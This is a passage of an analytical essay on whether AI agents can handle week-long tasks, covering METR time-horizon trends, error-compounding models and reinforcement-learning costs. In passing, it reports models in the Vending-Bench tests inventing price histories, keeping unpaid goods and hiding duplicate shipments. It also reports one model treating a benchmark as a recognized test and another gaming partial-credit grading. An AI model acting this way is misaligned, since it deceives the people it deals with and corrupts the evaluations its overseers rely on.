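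Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and became slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. He tried not to look at the results first, but the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the choices.

### The record since March 2025

Enough new measurements now exist to compare with the curves. Each row of the table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success or 50 minutes at 50%, and shows the time horizon each of the three curves gives for a later model.

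| Later model | Seven-month doublings | 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025, 80% | 25 min | 32 min | 33 min | 25 min |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 80% | 45 min | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | about 1.2 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026, 80% | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | perhaps 3–5 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025, 50% | 1.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
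| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 50% | 2.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 12 hours, or 5–8 after corrections |
| Best public models, November 2026, 50% | 6 hours | 18 hours | 40 hours | up to 27 hours |

The 80% figure for November is the rough estimate from earlier, not a measurement. METR also changed its tasks twice over this period, so only large differences mean much.

*AI 2027* forecast 80% horizons, and the models' 80% horizons have stayed below its curve. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the old seven-month doubling trend. Slow growth in 80% horizons during 2025 accounted for about seven months of the shift to later dates in the December model. Nearly a year after METR published its original trend, titotal wrote that METR's plain exponential had held up and *AI 2027*'s prediction had not.

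At 50% success, by contrast, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 were at or above the superexponential curve, and the models of November 2026 were below it but far above the seven-month line. If the estimate for November is roughly right, the seven-month line no longer fits the results at 80% success either.

Kokotajlo had expected growth to slow. In December 2025 he thought the recent speed-up probably wasn't the start of a superexponential curve, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to be superexponential. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly expanded RL, which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace. Three months later, according to AI Futures Project, he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, so growth hasn't yet slowed as Kokotajlo expected.

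The remaining possibilities are that progress sped up once or that it keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested these against each other using four measures of AI progress: METR's 50% horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics score and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

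Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up. The best predictions on those three came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For METR's time horizons, a straight line means steady exponential growth, so the trend was better described as a switch to a faster exponential than as a growth rate that keeps rising.

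Its lead was small, and several curves that bend continuously also predicted well on each measure. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The eight candidates included one that becomes infinite on a finite date, though not the particular formula from *AI 2027*. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on other work, which would include most of what the charity's analyst does.

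METR's November figures, which came after this study, don't resolve the question either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is consistent with both a new, steady pace and *AI 2027*'s curve. On that curve, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months in March 2025 to 2.5 months by November 2026, averaging 3.6 months over the period.

The measurements are so far too imprecise to show whether the trend is exponential or faster. A steady 4.5-month doubling time and the superexponential curve differ by only 16% after eleven months and by a factor of 2.2 after twenty. When METR (2026) introduced its larger task set in January, the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

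A single change of speed is therefore the better default, since it predicts at least as well and needs no theory about infinite horizons. The evidence should become much clearer during 2027, because by that July the superexponential curve would give an 80% horizon of a work month, while steady 4.5-month doublings would give about 19 hours. To tell them apart, METR will have to build tasks that take a skilled person weeks and pay people to attempt them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that the cost would make METR almost entirely stop measuring horizons by then.

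## Whether mistakes pile up as tasks get longer

A 50% time horizon alone isn't enough to tell how often an agent would finish a much longer job, or how short a job must be for its result to be reliable. Both depend on what happens after the agent makes a mistake. An agent that never noticed the refunded gifts in the charity's totals would carry the error into every later chart, and the report would be wrong even if the agent did every other step well. If agents make mistakes like this at a steady rate and never repair them, they will fail at nearly all long jobs.

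### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this worry into a formula. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. For a task of length *t* and a horizon of *T*:

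success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

The best public models have a 27-hour horizon, so a work month of 167 hours is 6.2 half-lives. By this formula, they would finish a month-long task about 1.4% of the time and an 80-hour job like the analyst's 13% of the time. Their horizon would be 8.7 hours at an 80% success rate and only 23 minutes at 99%. Even if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach 27 hours.

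Ord found that the formula fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's curve did, though it needs only one number for each agent and the curve needs two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they should have completed 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the expected figure as 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Perhaps people are better than AI agents at repairing failed subtasks. Ord also pointed out that the data combine testers of different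 ability, which would make the overall success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant risk of failure.

### Testing the formula on METR's results

If the formula is right, an agent's 50% horizon should always be log 0.5 / log 0.8, or 3.1, times its 80% horizon. For GPT-5, tdo gave METR's figures as 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. METR's horizons for models from 2026 don't fit either:

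| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5.2 |

The individual ratios are imprecise. If Opus 4.6's 50% horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval, its ratio would be 4.5 instead of 10. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the ratio fell to about 4. But every ratio is above 3.1, so these agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a single half-life would imply.

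The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR makes six attempts at each task. On about two-thirds of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, all six of GPT-5's attempts had the same result. The half-life formula gives GPT-5 a success rate between 40% and 63% on tasks in this range. If every task had the success rate the formula gives for its length, all six attempts would have the same result on only 3–7% of them.

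A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the high ratio even if the agent never recovers from mistakes. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon would be 118 minutes and its 80% horizon 21 minutes, a ratio very close to GPT-5's. The agent would fail some short tasks because they are hard and still complete some long ones because they are easy.

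By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the risk change:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent's risk per hour after ten hours is about 40% of what it was after one hour, and at 0.37, a person's is 23%.

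METR's data record whether an agent passed each task, but not when it went wrong. The falling risk is therefore inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord warned that the risk could be constant within every task without appearing constant in the combined results. Hamilton's *k* is better evidence about how success changes with task length than about whether agents repair their mistakes.

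The choice of curve matters a lot far from the 50% horizon. The next table assumes a 50% horizon of 27 hours for all three curves and gives METR's curve the slope it had for GPT-5.

| | Constant risk | Falling risk, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an 80-hour task | 13% | 26% | 29% |
| Success on a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 13% | 19% |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.9 hours |
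| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

Dropping the half-life model raises an agent's estimated chance of completing a month's work about tenfold, but greatly weakens the case for trusting it without supervision. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than his own. In Ord's example, the 99% horizons from the two fits differed by a factor of twenty, and Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

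A 26% success rate can still be useful if someone can easily tell which attempts worked. An agent would need about four attempts on average to succeed once. For software with good tests, the extra attempts take only computing time. For the donor report, the finance director would have to read about four versions and know which one was right.

### Long runs with the plan supplied

To see how errors build up within a run, researchers need tasks where every step is equally hard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built one from simple addition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task didn't require the model to plan or recall facts.

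If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it completes with a success rate of *s* is:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test therefore makes the run ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why the length of tasks models can complete can grow exponentially even while scores on short tests seem to level off.

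The models did not last as long as this arithmetic suggests. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, had to answer without reasoning beforehand, it was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models from the same family lasted longer than smaller ones, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run continued.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models get worse over a long task because the text grows long or because it contains their own earlier mistakes. They edited the models' past answers to control how many were wrong. When all the past answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. As the researchers inserted more wrong answers, the same models made more mistakes of their own, and increasing model size didn't fix this.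 The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. One possible reason for it is that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have taught them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have ignored the old answers, since their written reasoning didn't refer to them.

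Thinking also helped when models had to add up many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four additions without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest sum that each leading model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 10,000 steps and Claude about one every 2,000. A test of single steps would hardly detect that difference.

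Adding numbers is very different from remote work. A person would use a spreadsheet, and the scoring fails a run for any mistake, even one the model later corrects. But the paper also reports self-conditioning in more realistic tests of web shopping and household tasks. Its most useful result for long jobs is that an early error can both make the total wrong and make further errors more likely.

### A simulated year in business

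In business, most mistakes do some harm without ending the job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each subtask was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. Models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain them. The paper mentions OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that a lack of long-term coherence kept AI from becoming a "digital co-worker".

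Newer models do much better on the successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year. A model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over several runs, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A model that regularly got stuck in loops would be unlikely to average thirty times its starting money.

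Newer models don't always earn more, however. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182, though results vary enough between runs that the difference could be chance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It recognized the test from the paper about it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some of its suspicion was justified, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, but a model can stay coherent for a year and still make poor decisions throughout.

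Honesty affects the scores too. In Andon Labs' September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real business that behaved like this would soon lose its suppliers, so the balances overstate how well the models would run one. *AutoVend* (2026) argues more broadly that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It describes new benchmarks from 2026 in which agents run online shops, a supermarket or several stores sharing a warehouse. Some now trace profits and losses to particular decisions.

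Real customers have been harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed in December 2026 had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total. The worst performer, which offered same-day funeral programmes, had lost $503. This is weak evidence about coherence, because new businesses often lose money at first and there is no human group to compare these with. But it does show that a simulation can leave out much of the difficulty of running a business.

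Long software projects show a similar pattern. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. More careful arithmetic wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because an agent that picks the wrong measure on the first day can carry out every later step correctly and still produce work that isn't useful.

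### What can stop an error from spreading

If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, fatal mistakes become a tenth as common, and under the half-life formula its horizon grows tenfold. But asking a model to check itself is not very reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told non-thinking models to verify their answers at each turn, the instruction only partly prevented self-conditioning. An outside check, such as a software test, doesn't rely on the model to find its own mistakes, but it catches only what somebody thought to test. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

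Shortening the record also helps. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models by removing earlier turns. Their task is ideal for this because the model needs only the current total from the past. In other tasks, someone has to decide what can safely be left out. In the donor report, a summary that omitted the director's decision on day six would introduce a new error while removing old ones.

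External notes let an agent keep details that a summary drops. It is hard to say how much they reduce errors, because a Vending-Bench balance reflects both the notes and the quality of the model. The experiment with altered records also suggests a risk. If an agent writes a wrong total in its notes on day two, it will reread that total for the rest of the job, and it may trust a tidy note more than it should. Notes probably work best when they record where each figure came from, so that the agent can check it.

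Several agents could check one another's work. If three agents were each right 99% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. A task could then run for over 2,000 steps, rather than 69, before its chance of success fell to 50%. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps models could complete. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent agents. A reviewer with different information, such as the charity's accounts, could catch errors that ten copies of the analyst would miss.

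People usually get better at a job by doing it, which may be part of why their success falls more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Models can learn from examples in their context window. Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from the same ability, with the model learning from its own bad examples as readily as from good ones. *AutoVend* cites benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether agents can turn experience into reusable skills. Learning during use remains the least proven of these remedies, but it would probably help the analyst most, because so much of the job is finding out how one charity works.

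### Whether larger models recover better

Better models make fewer mistakes. In Hamilton's analysis, progress over the years came from a lower risk of failure at every point in a task, while *k* hardly changed. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower *k*, closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was only average. He was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other models, though he noted that there was little data on any one model. For the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones.

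The addition experiments are more direct. Larger models stayed accurate for longer and coped better with a long record, but their own earlier errors still made them more likely to make new ones, except in models that RL had taught to think before answering. This is encouraging for people who expect more training to produce agents that can handle long tasks, since RL is the part of training that AI companies have been expanding fastest. However, the experiments tested only one family of open models on addition, and ignoring a wrong total is easier than discovering that it is wrong and tracing the error through a week of work.

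Horizons could keep growing even if recovery never improves, because a lower rate of mistakes lengthens them at every success rate. With *k* at 0.6, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 530 hours to have an 80% chance of completing an eighty-hour task. That is 4.3 doublings from 27 hours, or about 15 months at METR's latest pace and two and a half years at the old one. These estimates apply to tasks like METR's, where the instructions are clear from the start. If agents can't recover from misunderstandings, fewer slips will help them much less on jobs where the goal is usually wrong at first.

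## Whether reinforcement learning can reach tasks that last weeks

Having a model practise two-week jobs like the charity analyst's would take a great deal of time and computing power. The sceptics doubt RL largely for this reason, and most replies to them suggest ways to avoid full-length practice.

### What a week-long attempt costs

Compare tasks that take a person ten minutes with tasks that take a 40-hour week. Suppose that:

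- the agent writes 2,000 tokens for every minute the work would take a person;
- it writes 100 tokens a second, which makes it three times as fast as the person, and never waits for a tool or a reply;
- a program gives each attempt one grade, pass or fail, at the end;
- the model makes sixteen attempts at each task, so that the training program can compare them.

| | Ten-minute task | One-week task |
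|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 4.8 million |
| Time per attempt | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Attempts per day by one copy | 432 | 1.8 |
| Grades per billion tokens | 50,000 | 208 |
| Tasks covered per billion tokens | 3,125 | 13 |
| Time for 1,000 updates, one after another | 2.3 days | 18 months |

The week-long task is 240 times as long, so the same computing power produces 1/240 as many grades. The gap is probably wider, because each new token takes more computation when the text before it is longer. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that attempts of more than 50,000 tokens already made their training runs substantially more expensive.

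A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once, so it isn't limited to 1.8 attempts a day. More chips shorten the 18 months much less, because each update is supposed to use attempts by the latest version of the model. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself. They can skip the two days that the charity's contractor takes to answer an email only if they simulate the contractor.

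A single grade also doesn't show which actions helped. In Mehta and colleagues' tasks, a successful agent made 30–40 tool calls and used 80,000–100,000 tokens. At that rate, a week-long attempt would contain about 1,900 actions, and the simplest form of RL makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely, depending on the grade. If the analyst fails because of the refunds counted on day two, the program also discourages the good question asked on day one. Enough attempts will average this out, but longer tasks need more attempts, and each attempt takes more compute. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, describe this as a major bottleneck. They group actions with similar intentions, so that evidence about one action also counts for others like it.

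RL also needs some successes to start from. If a model passes 1% of its attempts, 85% of groups of sixteen attempts will contain no passes. This used to be a strong reason to think training on week-long tasks was out of reach, but it no longer applies to tidy software tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon would pass more than 40% of 40-hour tasks like METR's, so nearly every group would contain both passes and failures. For that kind of work, the main remaining obstacle is cost.

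### Why the gains might slow down

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), by Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, compares how much a model can learn from each token in RL and in pretraining. In pretraining, the correct next token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and around 3 bits once the model predicts most text well. In RL, a pass or fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model passes half the time. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. RL on such tasks would then offer roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. For the week-long task in the table, the ratio would be about 1 to 14 million.

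Ord cautioned against taking this ratio at face value, partly because it compares the most a model could learn, not what it does learn. A model also gains little from the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, while finding out whether it completed a task is nearly always useful. But he thought the shortage of information would make models narrower. DeepMind once hoped that its Atari-playing system would use what it learned from one game in others, but found that practice on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. If Ord is right, RL will make agents very good at what companies choose to train, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

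His second argument is about money. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read the slopes off charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. Giving o1 a hundred times as much RL raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%. Letting it think a hundred times as long raised the score from about 20% to 80%. By that measure, a 10,000-fold increase in RL is worth only as much as a 100-fold increase in thinking time. RL was still a bargain in 2024 and 2025 because companies had started with so little of it:

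| Computation spent on RL, compared with pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Effect of the last tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% more |
| The same | 2 | 82% more |
| 10 times as much | 11 | 5.5 times as much |
| 100 times as much | 101 | 9.2 times as much |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested its Grok 4 had already reached the third row. That November, Ord thought the other leading companies weren't far behind. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

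The same argument can explain why time horizons began to double faster in 2024. If companies were multiplying a tiny RL budget by ten every few months, that growth had to slow once RL made up a large share of the total. Horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months. Daniel Kokotajlo expected a slowdown for this reason. But Epoch AI pointed out that heavier RL, longer thinking and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much RL contributed to the speedup.

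Looking at companies separately gives better evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in the second half of that year, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. Both may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale RL, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, the overall trend has stayed steep partly because Anthropic took the lead just after its own jump, and a slowdown may still be coming.

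The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. One of Ord's premises also looks weaker now. He wrote that pretraining had stalled, but in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined new figures from OpenAI on how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own codebase before any RL. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. We can't tell from the error alone whether larger training runs or better methods were responsible. Still, a company that is spending more on pretraining can also spend more on RL without raising RL's share of the total.

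Ord's 10,000-fold figure has problems too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. In another, much smaller experiment, changing the RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope of Ord's line would reduce 10,000 to 100, making RL as good a use of compute as longer thinking. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost.

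Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. An RL attempt consists largely of a model doing a task, so the cost of an attempt should fall at a similar rate. In about two and a half to three and a half years, a week-long attempt would then cost as much as a ten-minute attempt does now. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small, cheap models tend to do better on them than in general use. The estimate still suggests that the 240-fold difference would delay RL on week-long tasks by a few years rather than permanently prevent it, provided someone can supply and grade the tasks.

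### Grading more than the end

The obvious way to get more training signal from a long attempt is to give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the training-data company Surge AI, had graders check each requirement separately, so an agent could score eight out of ten. Before reinforcement learning, the model fully completed only 16.8% of the tasks when given four attempts at each. With partial credit, it earned some reward on 82.7%.

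An agent could earn some of that reward without getting anything right. To encourage the model to keep trying, the researchers set a minimum score for weak attempts. An agent that made six tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally got 0.4, even if everything it produced was wrong. An agent that met four out of ten requirements got the same score. An earlier version rewarded the opening parts of an attempt as well as the whole, but the researchers dropped it because the model learned to do well on the openings instead of finishing the task.

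A grader for the donor report could give points for totals that match the accounts and for a breakdown by campaign. The person writing the grader could reward the analyst for asking the director who counts as a donor only by knowing in advance that the analyst should ask this. Ord accepted that partial scores could raise the one-bit limit, but doubted that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from each attempt. Even a hundred useful bits from a week-long attempt would leave RL far behind pretraining.

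If a program can't check the work, another model can grade it against written criteria. This grader can judge whether a memo is clear, but it can also make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit. For example, a grader that hasn't seen a charity's accounts may give a higher score to a tidy report that wrongly counts refunds than to a messy one that correctly leaves them out.

Even so, companies are getting results with RL on work without a definite right answer. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL on finance, law, consulting and operations tasks, such as writing a chronology for a lawsuit, with rewards designed for each task. The resulting model beat the open model it started from on all six of the company's office-work benchmarks, by 4.1 points on average. The gain is modest and reported by a company about its own product, but it is evidence against the strongest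 version of the sceptics' claim, that RL improves only work a program can check.

### Building an office to practise in

According to *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the most obvious kind of RL environment is a copy of a popular website or business tool, such as Amazon or the project tracker Linear. A model can order a thousand pizzas on a copy of a delivery site without sending real orders to a restaurant.

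Developers imitate a job by filling a simulated workplace with records and colleagues. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues' *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) simulates a company's customer support department, with 23 tools and over 2,500 records of 14 kinds. Experts write the marking criteria. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 completed 37% of new tasks in the same environment, up from 25%.

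For the 2026 study that trained on office work, researchers wrote 430 tasks that strong models couldn't reliably complete, using spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. They threw out 27 because the tasks relied on outside services that limit use or because they didn't run the same way every time. Both conditions are common in remote work, so excluding them makes the training tasks less like the real job. The director who redefines a donor on day six can appear in a training environment only if someone scripts her or has a model play her part.

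The "long-horizon" tasks are also short. At 2,000 tokens per minute of human work, 80,000–100,000 tokens correspond to 40–50 minutes. A 40-hour week is about 50 to 60 times as long, though other research teams train on longer material.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize to build environments that cover whole jobs. Their diagnosis of RL is close to Ord's. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they wrote that skills learned through RL generalised poorly and broke down quickly outside the situations a model had trained on. They blamed narrow training material rather than RL itself. Before GPT-3, developers had tuned language models separately for each task, and much larger and more varied training made most of that unnecessary. Mechanize's founders expected the same to happen with RL once developers trained models in thousands of different environments.

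They also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. If companies spent as much computation on RL as on pretraining, they would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years, which is similar to the total effort spent on Windows Server 2008.

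Ten thousand years of continuous work is 526 million ten-minute tasks or 2.2 million tasks that each take a 40-hour week. In a 2025 post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought an AI company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, and priced an hour of a decent engineer's time at $100. At that rate, the week-long tasks would cost $2.2 billion if each took ten hours to build. If each took a hundred hours, they would cost $22 billion, most of the $30 billion or so that he thought OpenAI might spend on everything in 2025. Developers can save a lot by making many similar tasks at once, but this reduces the variety that Barnett and colleagues say RL needs.

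They call their solution replication training. A developer gives the model a detailed specification of an existing program, and the model has to write software that behaves exactly the same way. The internet is full of software to copy, some of which took months to build, and a grader can compare the copy with the original. To succeed, a model has to follow instructions precisely, detect and recover from its earlier mistakes, and keep going after a setback. These skills are a good deal of what an agent needs for long tasks.

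Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests are hard to write and that engineers rarely need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that replication training will lead to full automation, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or plan outside software. The donor report has no original to compare with, and most of the job is finding out what the specification should be. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading AI companies that they need many more, but it is more credible because it expects its best idea to fall short of full automation.

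In 2025, Greenblatt warned against expecting a sudden jump from better environments, because he thought they had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024 and so were part of the existing trend. He thought models might build good environments mostly by themselves once they had an 80% time horizon of about 24 hours, which he guessed was about three years away. If that horizon is now three to five hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 24 hours in 8 to 11 months.

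### Whether short practice carries over

Training on 2.2 million week-long tasks is unnecessary if shorter tasks teach most of the same skills. Kokotajlo's view that long tasks are only the "cherry on top" depends on this assumption, and several recent experiments have tested parts of it.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports the clearest case of training on short jobs failing to carry over to longer ones. Nie, Lan and colleagues trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step jobs, such as sorting a table and then filtering it. It completed all 20 four-step test jobs, but only 5 of 20 eight-step jobs and no sixteen-step jobs. When they trained the same kind of model on sixteen-step jobs, it completed 17 of 20.

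The model struggled with longer jobs because it couldn't pick out the relevant information as tables accumulated, not because of the length itself. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, the model trained on four-step jobs completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step jobs, which showed that it could do each step. That is encouraging for anyone designing an agent's memory, but the researchers' program was given the correct next step and used it to choose what to show. An analyst has to work out alone which earlier information matters, such as a note from day two that is needed on day eight.

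This experiment used supervised training, in which the model copies correct actions, so it is only indirect evidence about RL. Model size also seems to help, since a model with 27 billion parameters and no special training completed 16 of the 20 longest jobs when every table was visible.

Other results are more favourable. *h1* (2025) trained a model with RL on short problems joined into gradually longer ones. The model did better than one given ordinary RL on problems from the same set, even when each had 128 tries, which suggests that it learned something new and didn't just become more consistent. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to follow instructions in single replies. The model's largest gain, 22.1 percentage points, was in remembering instructions over a long conversation. Training on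 short tasks therefore improved performance on longer ones, in a skill the analyst needs every day.

RL can also directly teach models to use memory. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), small models learned to keep notes in files they could edit, and the habit carried over to tests outside their training. A model with 4 billion parameters became competitive with one of 35 billion on a set of real programming problems. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their agent for extremely long tasks improved on other coding tasks.

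Transfer between kinds of work seems real but smaller. Mehta and colleagues' model, which had practised only office tasks, gave these results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, tasks using many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

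The model's habits changed too. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, although nobody had trained it on software. On a data task outside the training, the original model divided two columns the wrong way round and reported conversion rates above 100%. The trained model used the order of events to work out which column to divide by. Checking work and questioning implausible numbers would help with almost any job.

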